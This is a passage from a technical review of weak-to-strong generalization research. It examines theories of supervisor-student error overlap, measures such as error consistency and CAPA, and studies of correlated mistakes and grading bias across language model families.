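Dong and colleagues' measure of overlap also has a problem. A CLIP model and a ResNet have feature lists of different lengths, and the entries don't correspond, so they matched the two feature spaces with a random rotation to compare directions. A random rotation contains no information about either model, so the result depends only on the intrinsic dimensions and feature widths. For ResNet-50, multiplying the two intrinsic dimensions and dividing by CLIP's feature width gives $443 \times 522 / 768 = 301.1$, and the reported overlap is 301.06. Dividing by the smaller of the two widths in this way reproduces all five overlaps on the face task to within 0.2%.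 On the digits, dividing by the larger width comes within 8% of every reported value.

Two image models with these dimensions would therefore get about the same score whether or not they had learned anything in common. On the face task, the models with a lower $d_{sw}/d_w$ were the three larger ResNets, which have longer feature lists. The language test has a similar weakness, because it samples parameters separately from each model and then compares them as if they corresponded. The reported overlap also fell as model size grew, from 81 for BERT-Tiny (4.4 million weights) to 8.5 for BERT-Medium (41.4 million).

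Other tests better supported the part of the theory about noise. When Dong and colleagues added random errors to the supervisor's training labels, PGR rose on all three tasks, as it should if the student gains by averaging out noise. These tests do not establish that relatedness between real models reduces the gain.

### Errors of equal size and different structure

In their experiment on science questions, Burns and colleagues controlled overlap more directly by building the supervisors from a subset of the student's own features. They trained each supervisor on 10,000 questions and the student on the supervisor's labels for 13,000 others. The variance theory predicts a result for each kind of weak label they used.

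| Source of the weak labels | Expected from the theory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor using a subset of the student's features | $d_{sw} = d_w$, so the student inherits all the noise | Little gain over the supervisor |
| Correct labels with random flips, matched for accuracy | Errors lie outside the student's features and average out | Student much more accurate than its labels |
| Supervisor with 300 features, plus random flips | Only the flips average out | About the accuracy of the 300-feature supervisor without the flips |

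With the subset supervisors, the student agreed with the weak labels far more often than the labels were correct, so it was copying mistakes. Agreement was still below 100%, probably because the student had limited data and a light penalty on large coefficients.

The results fit the theory but don't test its assumption that the supervisor's error is mostly noise. A classifier limited to a few features also makes mistakes because it can't represent the task. The student inherited those mistakes too, as the projection argument predicts for mistakes of any cause.

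Burns and colleagues then varied which questions had wrong labels in their main language experiments. For each dataset they made several sets of labels, all as accurate as a real weak supervisor's. One set had errors on random questions, another on the longest questions and another on the shortest. A fourth had errors where the strong ceiling model was least confident, and a fifth where it was most confidently right.

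PGR varied widely between these sets of labels. Students learned the errors on long questions much faster than they learned a real supervisor's errors. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training and did not start copying the errors later, as they often did with a real supervisor's labels.

A student can easily simulate a supervisor's errors on long questions, however the supervisor was pretrained, because almost any language model can represent the length of a question. A person who gets tired while reading long documents could make the same kind of error.

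### Errors that more labels do not remove

The variance formula doesn't cover the case where both models learn the same false claim from their pretraining text, such as that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Dong and colleagues assume that both models' features can represent the task almost perfectly, and that noise in the supervisor's $n$ labels causes most of its error. Under these assumptions, the supervisor would come close to the truth with enough labels. But a misconception from pretraining may survive finetuning on thousands of correct labels if none of them concerns it.

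For bias, the error that isn't noise, their theorem provides only an upper bound. The student's bias is at most the supervisor's bias plus the error that the student's features make unavoidable. The correlation dimension doesn't appear in this bound, so the bound gives no reason to expect the student to have more or less bias when its supervisor is related. Bias may also be the larger problem in practice, since it accounted for much more of the student's loss than variance did in the GPT-2 and Qwen experiments by Xu and colleagues.

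Yao and colleagues include a lasting bias in their model of pretraining. Let $r$ be the distance between the student's weights and the ideal weights. Near the ideal, they proved that the pull of training towards the truth is at least

$$\mu r^2 - \varphi r$$

where $\mu$ measures how strongly correct labels would pull the student in and $\varphi$ limits how far the weak labels distort that pull. The expression is positive only when $r$ is greater than $\varphi/\mu$, so the guarantee stops at that distance from the truth. More weak labels reduce random noise but don't change $\varphi$. A false belief common to both models could contribute to it, but the theorem takes $\varphi$ as given and does not relate it to shared pretraining.

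*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) extended the variance theory to one kind of systematic error. Its example is a model that has to tell cows from camels when most cows are photographed in pastures and most camels in deserts. Photographs with unusual backgrounds are a minority, and their share can differ between the supervisor's labelled data and the student's unlabelled data.

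If the minority's share is the same in both datasets, the student always outperforms its supervisor given enough weak labels, and the gain is larger when the two models represent backgrounds differently. If the shares differ, the student can perform worse than its supervisor, even with unlimited weak labels and no overlap between the two models' background features.

Take a minority share of 40% in the supervisor's data, 10% in the student's and 50% in the test. With no overlap, the errors are proportional to

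$$\text{supervisor: } p + 0.01\,s \qquad\qquad \text{student: } 1 + 0.09\,s$$

Here $s$ measures how sharply the two kinds of background differ, and $p$ is one more than the number of directions the supervisor uses to represent backgrounds. With $p = 3$ and $s = 10$, the supervisor's error is 3.1 and the student's is 1.9. With $s = 50$, the supervisor's is 3.5 and the student's is 5.5. A student that has little in common with its supervisor is therefore not guaranteed to outperform it.

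The predicted effect of similarity held in simulations. On real images, Liu and colleagues tested ten pairs of vision models and varied the minority shares, and the average gain shrank as the difference between the shares grew. This theory still doesn't cover a common falsehood, because in it both models can represent the task exactly and the supervisor's error would vanish with unlimited correct labels.

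### What the supervisor cannot represent

Features that the supervisor and student share can be an advantage when errors come from the supervisor's limitations. In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) analysed what the student loses when its supervisor lacks features the task requires.

They compare the two models on the same finetuning examples, which avoids having to match one model's features with the other's. For each model they calculate the inner product of the features for every pair of examples. The resulting matrix, $K$, records which examples the model represents as similar. From it they derive

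$$P = \tfrac{1}{N}K\left(\tfrac{1}{N}K + \beta I\right)^{-1}$$

where $N$ is the number of examples, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\beta$ sets the strength of regularization. Applied to a list of answers, one for each example, $P$ keeps roughly the part that the model can learn from its main features and removes the rest. With $P_w$ for the supervisor, $P_s$ for the student and $y$ for the correct answers, they proved that the average squared difference between the student and the strong ceiling is approximately

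$$\frac{1}{N}\left\lVert P_s(I-P_w)\,y\right\rVert^2$$

The factor $I-P_w$ picks out the part of the correct answers that the supervisor can't learn. Multiplying by $P_s$ keeps only what the student could have learned from correct labels. This remaining part is smaller when the supervisor has more of the relevant features, so the student can lose less.

In a small example from the paper, the correct answer $y$ and an unrelated quantity $\zeta$ both have variance 1. The supervisor's only useful feature is the mixture $\sqrt{0.6}\,y + \sqrt{0.4}\,\zeta$, while the student has $y$ as a separate feature.

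1. The best the supervisor can do is multiply its feature by $\sqrt{0.6}$, which gives the prediction $0.6y + 0.49\zeta$.
2. Its error has two parts, 0.16 from the missing $0.4y$ and 0.24 from the unwanted $\zeta$, so the total is 0.40.
3. The student can fit $0.6y$ but has no feature for $\zeta$. Its prediction is $0.6y$, and its error is 0.16.

The ceiling error is close to zero, so the PGR measured by squared error is 0.6. If the student also had a feature for $\zeta$, it would reproduce the supervisor's whole prediction and its error would stay at 0.40. If instead the supervisor had $y$ as a clean feature, neither model would make any error.

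The effect of shared features depends on which features are shared. Sharing $y$ helps because the supervisor then gives correct labels, but sharing $\zeta$ lets the student copy the supervisor's mistake. Pretraining on the same text could plausibly give two models more shared features of both kinds.

This also explains most of the apparent conflict with the variance formula. Xue and colleagues assume enough data to estimate the effect of each main feature accurately, so label noise has little influence and the error comes from missing features. Dong and colleagues assume that hardly any features are missing, so most of the error comes from label noise. A real small model probably has both problems, and neither theory shows which matters more for a given pair.

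### Testing the measure across many supervisors

The formula requires the correct answers, which aren't available in the situation that weak-to-strong experiments are meant to represent. Xue and colleagues therefore used the operator norm of $P_s(I-P_w)$, which researchers can calculate without labels. This norm is the largest factor by which the operator can stretch any list of answers. A larger norm should go with a larger error in the student.

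| Student | Supervisors | Tasks | Relation to the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT | 150 two-layer transformers | Three sets of molecular properties | All pretrained on the student's dataset |
| NV-Embed-v2, which turns text into numerical features | 22 other embedding models | Two sets of moral judgements | Other developers' models |
| Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension | One from the Qwen series, Qwen2.5-0.5B |

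The measure correlated strongly with the student's error across all three groups, including the Qwen-7B experiments, where the whole network was finetuned. Among the smaller supervisors of Qwen-7B, it also predicted performance better than size did.

For Qwen-7B, Xue and colleagues tried several settings of the measure on each dataset and reported the best correlation. Choosing the best setting requires knowing the students' errors, so the reported correlation is somewhat inflated. The worst setting still gave a correlation of around 0.6 on all three datasets.

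These tests measured the student's final error without holding the supervisor's accuracy fixed. A better supervisor usually has more of the features a task needs and also produces more accurate labels. The correlation could therefore be strong even if similarity made no difference between equally accurate supervisors. The tests also can't separate the effect of model family, because they included only one supervisor from the Qwen series.

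The molecular experiments show that models pretrained on the same data can still differ considerably, so shared data is only part of what two models may have in common. The 150 supervisors varied in width and had made between 1 and 50 passes through the same dataset. Some with a width of 64 produced better students than some with a width of 128, probably because they had trained for longer.

### Gains without different features

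A student can also gain when it has exactly the same features as its supervisor. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves this for ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients. A supervisor whose penalty is too small fits some of the noise in its labels. A student with a suitable penalty can shrink that noise, even though its features would let it reproduce all of it.

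The best penalty for the supervisor is $\sigma^2$ times the number of features divided by the number of labels. With 500 features, 2,000 labels and $\sigma^2 = 1$, it is 0.25. If the supervisor's penalty is smaller, a student with more weak labels than features can always improve on it. If the supervisor's penalty is 0.25 or more, the student can't beat it in this way.

The main variance formula has no such penalty, so noise in shared directions passes through it unchanged. In practice, the confidence term and early stopping may act like a penalty. If so, the gains in same-family experiments could come partly from how researchers trained the student, and a comparison between families would have to use the same training method for each.

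### When supervisor and student have different skills

Moniri and Hassani also studied a task that combines two skills, such as holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language. This requires the language's vocabulary and grammar, which are fairly easy to learn but specific to that language, and logical reasoning, which is much harder to learn but useful in many tasks. In their model, each skill is a direction in the input space, and the correct answer is the sum of an easy function of one direction and a hard function of the other.

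The supervisor starts from random weights and takes one training step on correct labels. It learns the easy direction, which represents the specific skill, and essentially nothing about the hard direction, which represents the general skill. The student already has the hard direction from pretraining. After one step on the supervisor's labels, the student's weights align with both directions.

The theorem describes the student's weights after a single training step and doesn't calculate its accuracy. Moniri and Hassani note that too much training on the supervisor's labels could make the student forget the hard skill. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) follows a related model through many training steps and proves that stopping early prevents this kind of forgetting. In that analysis, the student learns the supervisor's task and keeps knowledge of other tasks that the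 supervisor never had. This makes the student more broadly capable than its supervisor, but not necessarily more accurate on the labelled task.

Two models from one family could have different skills in this sense, because a small network may fail to learn reasoning that a large one learns from the same text. But the supervisor in the theorem has no relevant pretraining, so it can't have learned the same misconceptions as the student, whereas a supervisor from the student's family might have.

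## Measurements of how far language models make the same mistakes

If a weak supervisor and a strong student picked up the same misconceptions in pretraining, they should fail on the same questions, often with the same wrong answer. Researchers can check this by giving many models the same questions and comparing their mistakes. Models from different developers share a large part of their errors, and models from the same developer usually share only slightly more. The amount of overlap a study finds depends heavily on its baseline for chance agreement.

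### Correcting agreement for accuracy

Raw agreement is a poor measure of error overlap because good models agree on most questions by being right. Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results will match on 82%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency, which other researchers had devised to compare image classifiers with people:

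$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which the two models are both right or both wrong. The share expected if their mistakes were unrelated is $c_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the models' accuracies. A score of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means the models fail on exactly the same questions.

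Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement. It also ignores confidence, so a model that gives "yes" 51% and one that gives it 49% count as opposites. Goel and colleagues therefore proposed Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA, which has the same form but uses the probability each model gives to each option:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c^p_{\text{obs}} - c^p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c^p_{\text{exp}}}$$

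$$c^p_{\text{obs}} = \text{average of } \sum_o p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

$$c^p_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\times \text{average of } \frac{1}{m-1}$$

The averages are over questions, $o$ ranges over a question's options, and $m$ is the number of options. The observed term is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each sampled one from its own probabilities. In the expected term, $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities the models give to the correct option, and the remaining probability is spread evenly over the wrong options.

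In a hypothetical test of 100 four-option questions, two fully confident models each answer 80 correctly. Both are right on 72 questions and both are wrong on 12. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be expected to be right on 64 and wrong on 4. The error consistency is therefore (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.50. CAPA also depends on how often the models give the same wrong answer.

| Matching wrong answers among the 12 | Error consistency | CAPA |
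|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

CAPA stays above zero in the last row because the models are still right on the same questions more often than expected by chance. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the two measures are equal for fully confident models. Most weak-to-strong experiments on language tasks use yes-or-no questions.

### Hundreds of models on the same questions

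Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure. They took the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. One dataset, from a Hugging Face leaderboard, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. The other, from Stanford's HELM leaderboard, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions.

When two models on HuggingFace were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On Helm the figures were 60% and 33%. Every pair of models on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their deviations from human ratings were also strongly correlated.

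Kim and colleagues then used regression to separate the effects of a shared developer, a shared base architecture and accuracy. The table gives the change in the rate of matching wrong answers, in percentage points. The last two rows are sums of the regression's coefficients for accuracy.

| Property of the pair | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | No data |
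| Both models one standard deviation above average accuracy | +5.0 | +13.5 |
| One model that far above average, the other that far below | about −2 | about −3 |

On Helm, two accurate models from different companies would overlap far more in their mistakes than an average pair from the same company. On HuggingFace, company and architecture each mattered more than a one-step rise in accuracy. The last row is the closest to a weak-to-strong experiment, where the supervisor is much less capable than the student. The overlap in that row is slightly below average.

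Models from different companies can also have an undisclosed connection. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models. An experimenter going by company names would classify them as a cross-family pair.

### Overlap rises with capability

Goel and colleagues tested whether more accurate models make more similar mistakes, using 130 models and two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with the others in its group. They compared only models from different developers, so that distillation or continued training within one company could not produce the result. Average CAPA still rose strongly with accuracy on both benchmarks.

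Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty didn't seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. Some of the overlap may therefore arise after pretraining, and base models like those Burns and colleagues used may have less of it.

CAPA's definition of chance could also account for part of the trend. It assumes that an independent model would choose evenly among the wrong options, but test writers usually include one or two tempting ones. A weak model may pick any wrong option, while a stronger one rules out the absurd ones and errs only by picking a tempting one. Two strong models could then give the same wrong answers without having anything else in common.

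### Hard questions, tempting options and faulty answer keys

Differences in question difficulty can make two models' mistakes appear related, even on a measure that corrects for accuracy. Suppose half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and on the other half each model is right 50% of the time, independently of the other. Both models score 75%. They are both right or both wrong on 75% of questions, compared with the 62.5% expected from their accuracy alone, so their error consistency is 0.33, even though their results are independent among questions of the same difficulty.

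Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, studied shared mistakes among 18 models from six families. For each pair, they used the remaining models to estimate how hard each question was and how attractive each wrong option was, then corrected for both. Some pairs still failed together, and in the same way, more often than these estimates could explain.

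In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used a similar baseline for 38 models from 20 providers. They also had the models reply to open-ended prompts unrelated to the benchmarks, and used a compression program to estimate how differently each pair structured its replies. On all ten benchmarks, pairs that differed more tended to share fewer wrong answers. The average correlation was only −0.22 after controlling for capability and for similarity of meaning, but it links shared wrong answers to lasting characteristics of particular pairs of models.

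These corrections can also remove too much. If every model has learned the same falsehood from the web, a question about it looks hard and the false option looks attractive. The corrected measures therefore capture only the errors two models share beyond those most models share. A human supervisor might not believe the falsehood, so the errors these methods remove may matter more for the comparison with human supervision than the errors they keep.

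Errors in the tests are another source of overlap. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro and found that every pair shared wrong answers more often than random choice would produce. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same option that was marked wrong. Six of those questions had a faulty answer key or more than one correct option. Such questions are rare, but they make up a larger share of a model's recorded mistakes as it makes fewer real ones.

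### Questions without answer options

Multiple-choice data cannot show which mistakes models would make without answer options. The options can lead two models to pick the same wrong answer when they would have written different ones, and a lucky guess can hide that neither model knew the answer. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) posed 79 graduate-level science questions with and without options. With options, at least one model answered each question correctly. Without them, all the models failed on the same 10 questions (12.7%).

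Average accuracy also fell, from 66% to 51%, so joint failures should have risen somewhat anyway. Chen used five language models to grade the free-form answers, and grading mistakes could have affected the count. Failing the same question is also weaker evidence of a shared misconception than giving the same wrong answer.

Forecasts also allow models' errors to be compared without answer options. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Errors correlated at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. Leaving out 154 questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training barely changed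 the average correlation.

These correlations look very high, but the same outcome enters both models' errors, and this alone produces a large correlation. Imagine two forecasters who pick probabilities at random between 0 and 1 for events that happen half the time. The outcome has a variance of 1/4, and each random forecast adds 1/12, so their errors correlate at

$$\frac{1/4}{1/4 + 1/12} = 0.75$$

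Two independent forecasters who knew nothing would therefore get about the same figure as GPT-4o and Gemini. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common tendency.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open models 529 questions about quantities that one can only estimate, and measured the errors in powers of ten. All the models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. After the researchers removed that trend, the correlation between two models' average errors on each question was still 0.60 to 0.69.

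An audit flagged 5.5% of the answer key as possibly wrong, and dropping those questions made little difference. Errors were not distinguishably more correlated between models from the same family than between models from different families. The overlap in errors is therefore not just a by-product of the multiple-choice format, but it could still come from either common training text or the way the questions were written.

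### When a model grades a similar model

A grader that shares a model's mistake tends to mark it as correct. Goel and colleagues tested this with nine graders and 39 models, using MMLU-Pro questions that still make sense without their multiple-choice options. The models wrote free-form answers, and each grader judged them right or wrong without an answer key.

Qwen2.5-72B graded as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%, so the grader ranked the two models in the wrong order.

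The preference extended beyond related models. All nine graders gave higher scores to models that had a higher CAPA with them, and the correlation between score and CAPA averaged 0.84. Much of this correlation reflects accuracy, since accurate models earn higher scores and also resemble capable graders. Goel and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations that control for accuracy, which ranged from 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B and two Gemma 2 models. The control is imperfect because it uses accuracy on multiple-choice questions, while the graders scored free-form answers.

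Two other studies support the finding. Kim and colleagues found that using one model's answers as the answer key overstated the accuracy of less accurate models, especially those from the same company. Kuai and colleagues found that their two measures of overlap correlated at 0.51 and 0.52 with a grader's tendency to approve wrong answers. The correlations were 0.44 and 0.46 on MATH-500, a set of math problems they hadn't used to measure overlap.

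Grading resembles weak supervision when the labels are judgements of answers, as in reward modelling. A supervisor that makes the same mistakes as the student would approve the answers that most need correcting.

### How much a different family helps

Several 2026 studies compare same-family with cross-family pairs directly. Chen did so for 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from nine families. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tests nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tests 15 open models on true and false claims, using probes, simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. *Hidden Clones* (2026) covers 17 models that answer questions about images.

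| Study | Same-family error correlation | Cross-family error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, first type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, second type of probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| *Hidden Clones* | 0.67 | 0.53 |

Tasks and accuracies differ between rows, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. Same-family pairs have the higher correlation in every row, but the cross-family figure is always at least about 70% of the same-family one. Kohli's panel had only two same-family pairs, and its three most correlated pairs were all cross-family: Claude with Gemini, GPT-4o with Claude, and Mistral with DeepSeek. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) found no clear effect of family among 28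 models on four yes-or-no tasks after adjusting for capability and task.

Gorbett and colleagues also show why a lower correlation may bring little practical benefit. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If both models have an error rate of 20%, reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share of claims they both get wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. Reducing both error rates to 17% and leaving the correlation at 0.36 would lower it slightly more. In the actual data, the share of false claims accepted by both models fell from 9.8% to 8.9% in cross-family pairs with one type of probe, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with the other type.

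Models that differ more in design may share fewer errors. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compares recent language models with RoBERTa, which has a different architecture, on classifying political texts. RoBERTa's mistakes overlapped less with those of the newer models. RoBERTa is also older and was trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

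These results mean that weak-to-strong experiments can't use a supervisor from another developer as a substitute for one with independent errors. If a Qwen student gained equally from a Qwen and a Llama supervisor, shared mistakes could still have a large effect on the gain, because both supervisors might share about the same number of mistakes with the student.

The difference in overlap between same-family and cross-family pairs may also shrink as models improve. Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of models from different developers overlap more as the models become more capable, and overlap within a family has less room to rise if it is already high. The small gaps among Chen's 2026 models fit this, but none of these studies tracked both kinds of pair across generations of models. Goel and colleagues' trend also comes from models of similar accuracy, whereas weak-to-strong experiments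 pair a weaker model with a stronger one.

Researchers can measure how often each supervisor and student make the same mistakes instead of inferring it from their model families. They would have to do this after finetuning the supervisor, because learning the task changes which mistakes it makes, but before training the student.

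## Whether error overlap predicts the gain from weak supervision

If shared mistakes limit what a student can learn from its supervisor, the overlap between the two models' mistakes before training should predict the student's gain. Goel and colleagues tested this in the paper that introduced CAPA, their measure of error overlap, and found that students gained much more when the overlap was low. But overlap varied much more between tasks than between pairs of models on the same task, so the correlation can't show whether a supervisor from the student's own family is worse than one from another family. The results for individual pairs, given in the paper's appendix, differ very little between same-family and cross-family pairs.

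### Twelve pairs on fifteen tasks

Each of four supervisors labelled data for each of three students, which made 12 pairs.

| Developer | Supervisor | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| Meta | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Microsoft | phi-2 | None |

Only three pairs are same-family, one in each of the first three rows. The other nine are cross-family, including all three with phi-2.

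The 15 tasks came from the language tasks that Burns and colleagues had used. They include science questions, the sentiment of film reviews, and whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. All were yes-or-no questions, so guessing would give 50%. For each task, Goel and colleagues set aside 10,000 training examples, 1,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing. They split the training examples into random halves and then followed these steps:

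1. They finetuned the supervisor on correct labels for the first half.
2. They added a classification layer to the student and trained it, to find out how accurate the student was at the start.
3. They measured CAPA between the finetuned supervisor and this starting student on the validation questions.
4. They used the supervisor to label the second half and finetuned the student on those labels, with the confidence term from the OpenAI experiments.

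For the finetuning they used low-rank adapters, a cheaper method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone.

They defined the gain as the student's final accuracy minus its starting accuracy. They avoided PGR, which treats the strong ceiling as the maximum, because they thought a student might exceed that ceiling by learning from its supervisor. A student that started out less accurate than its supervisor and learned to copy it perfectly would have a PGR of 0 but would still show a gain on their measure.

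Averaged over all 180 combinations of pair and task, the accuracies were:

| Model | Accuracy | Above the starting student |
|---|---|---|
| Starting student | 75.1% | |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% | +4.1 |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% | +7.4 |
| Strong ceiling | 86.3% | +11.2 |
| Supervisor or ceiling model right | 89.2% | +14.1 |

Perfect imitation of the supervisor would have produced 4.1 of the student's 7.4 points. The other 3.3 points are the student's improvement over the supervisor, out of a possible 7.1, which gives a PGR of about 0.46.

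### A strong correlation that mostly follows accuracy

The correlation between CAPA and gain was −0.85, but it fell to −0.35 when Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap between the supervisor and the starting student. Similarity alone therefore accounts for about 72% of the variation in gain (0.85²), but for only about 12% (0.35²) of the variation that the accuracy gap leaves unexplained.

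The accuracy gap matters so much partly because of how the gain is defined. If every student simply imitated its supervisor, the gain would equal the gap. The gap also limits how high the similarity can be, as Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, explain. Their paper is mainly about comparing image classifiers with people, but they say that their points apply to the measure of Goel and colleagues too. Despite its correction for chance, error consistency can't be high when the two accuracies are far apart. If one model is right on 80% of questions and the other on 60%, they must differ on at least 20% of them. The highest possible score is then

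$$\frac{0.80 - 0.56}{1 - 0.56} \approx 0.55$$

where 0.56 is the agreement expected by chance.

A negative correlation between similarity and gain could appear even if shared mistakes had no effect on learning. Suppose the supervisor is 80% accurate on two tasks and the trained student reaches 85% on both. If the student starts at 60% on the first task and 80% on the second, it gains 25 and 5 points. Its initial similarity to the supervisor can't exceed 0.55 on the first task but could be as high as 1 on the second.

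The size of the drop also gives an idea of how closely the accuracy gap follows the other two quantities. With $x$ for similarity, $y$ for gain and $z$ for the gap, the partial correlation is

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose the gap correlates negatively with similarity and positively with gain, and equally strongly with both. Each of these correlations must then be about 0.88 in size for controlling for the gap to weaken the correlation between similarity and gain from −0.85 to −0.35.

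The remaining partial correlation of −0.35 may still reflect a real effect of shared mistakes, and Goel and colleagues report it as significant at the 1% level. But the 180 runs aren't independent, because all 12 pairs answered the same questions on each task and every model appears in several pairs. If only the 15 tasks counted as independent observations, a correlation of this size would have a p-value of about 0.2.

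Low similarity can also mean that the student hasn't learned the task. In the starting student, only the classification layer has been trained on the task, and it may not draw on much of the network's latent knowledge. The student's mistakes would then differ from the supervisor's, and finetuning would improve it a lot, even if the supervisor had no knowledge that the student lacked. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that CAPA can't detect this latent knowledge, and they ran a second analysis to separate its effect from the supervisor's contribution.

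### Elicitation and complementary knowledge

Burns and colleagues had explained the student's improvement by saying that weak supervision elicits knowledge the student gained in pretraining. Goel and colleagues proposed that the student also acquires complementary knowledge, which is what the supervisor gets right and the student would get wrong even after training on correct labels.

To separate the two, they finetuned a ceiling model on correct labels for the first half of the training data. The supervisor had learned from the same labels, so any difference between the two models should come mainly from the models themselves. They then split the test questions by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model were each right, and measured the weak-to-strong student's accuracy on each part.

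| | Ceiling model right | Ceiling model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right | 97.2% | 42.2% |
| Supervisor wrong | 71.9% | 12.2% |

The student was 71.9% accurate when only the ceiling model was right. Goel and colleagues attribute this to elicitation, because the weak labels generally pointed to the wrong answer in these cases. They attribute the student's 42.2% accuracy when only the supervisor was right to complementary knowledge. They conclude that elicitation is important but that students also learn from what their supervisors know.

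The average accuracies show how common each case is. The supervisor was right on 79.2% of questions, the ceiling model on 86.3%, and at least one of them on 89.2%, so both were right on $79.2 + 86.3 - 89.2 = 76.3\%$. Only the ceiling model was right on 10.0%, only the supervisor on 2.9%, and neither on 10.8%.

Multiplying by the student's accuracy in each case gives a contribution to its overall accuracy of about 7 points from elicitation and about 1 from complementary knowledge. These figures are rough because they combine averages over tasks on which the two cases are not equally common. Still, complementary knowledge can matter on only about 3% of test questions.

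This definition of complementary knowledge is narrower than the everyday meaning. In Moniri and Hassani's theory, the supervisor contributes a specialised skill, but that skill would not count as complementary knowledge here if the student would also have learned it from correct labels.

### How much could be chance

Finetuning is partly random, and a model trained on one half of the data won't give exactly the same answers as a copy trained on the other half. Goel and colleagues found that switching halves changed about 10% of predictions. They suggest that these random changes explain most of the student's 12.2% accuracy on questions that both other models got wrong. Since 42.2% is far above 12.2%, they attribute most of the difference to complementary knowledge.

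Random flips may explain more of the 42.2% than this comparison implies. Suppose retraining the ceiling model changes 10% of its answers but leaves its accuracy the same. On yes-or-no questions, half of those changes must then turn wrong answers into right ones, which is 5% of all questions. The original ceiling model was wrong on 13.7% of questions, so the retrained copy would correct $5/13.7$, or about 36%, of those mistakes without weak supervision.

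That rate is an average over all the ceiling model's mistakes. It could well be higher on questions the supervisor got right, because these are probably easier than the ones both models missed. A better baseline would come from training a second ceiling model on the other half of the correct labels and measuring its accuracy on the questions that only the supervisor got right. If that model also scored about 40%, there would be little left for complementary knowledge to explain.

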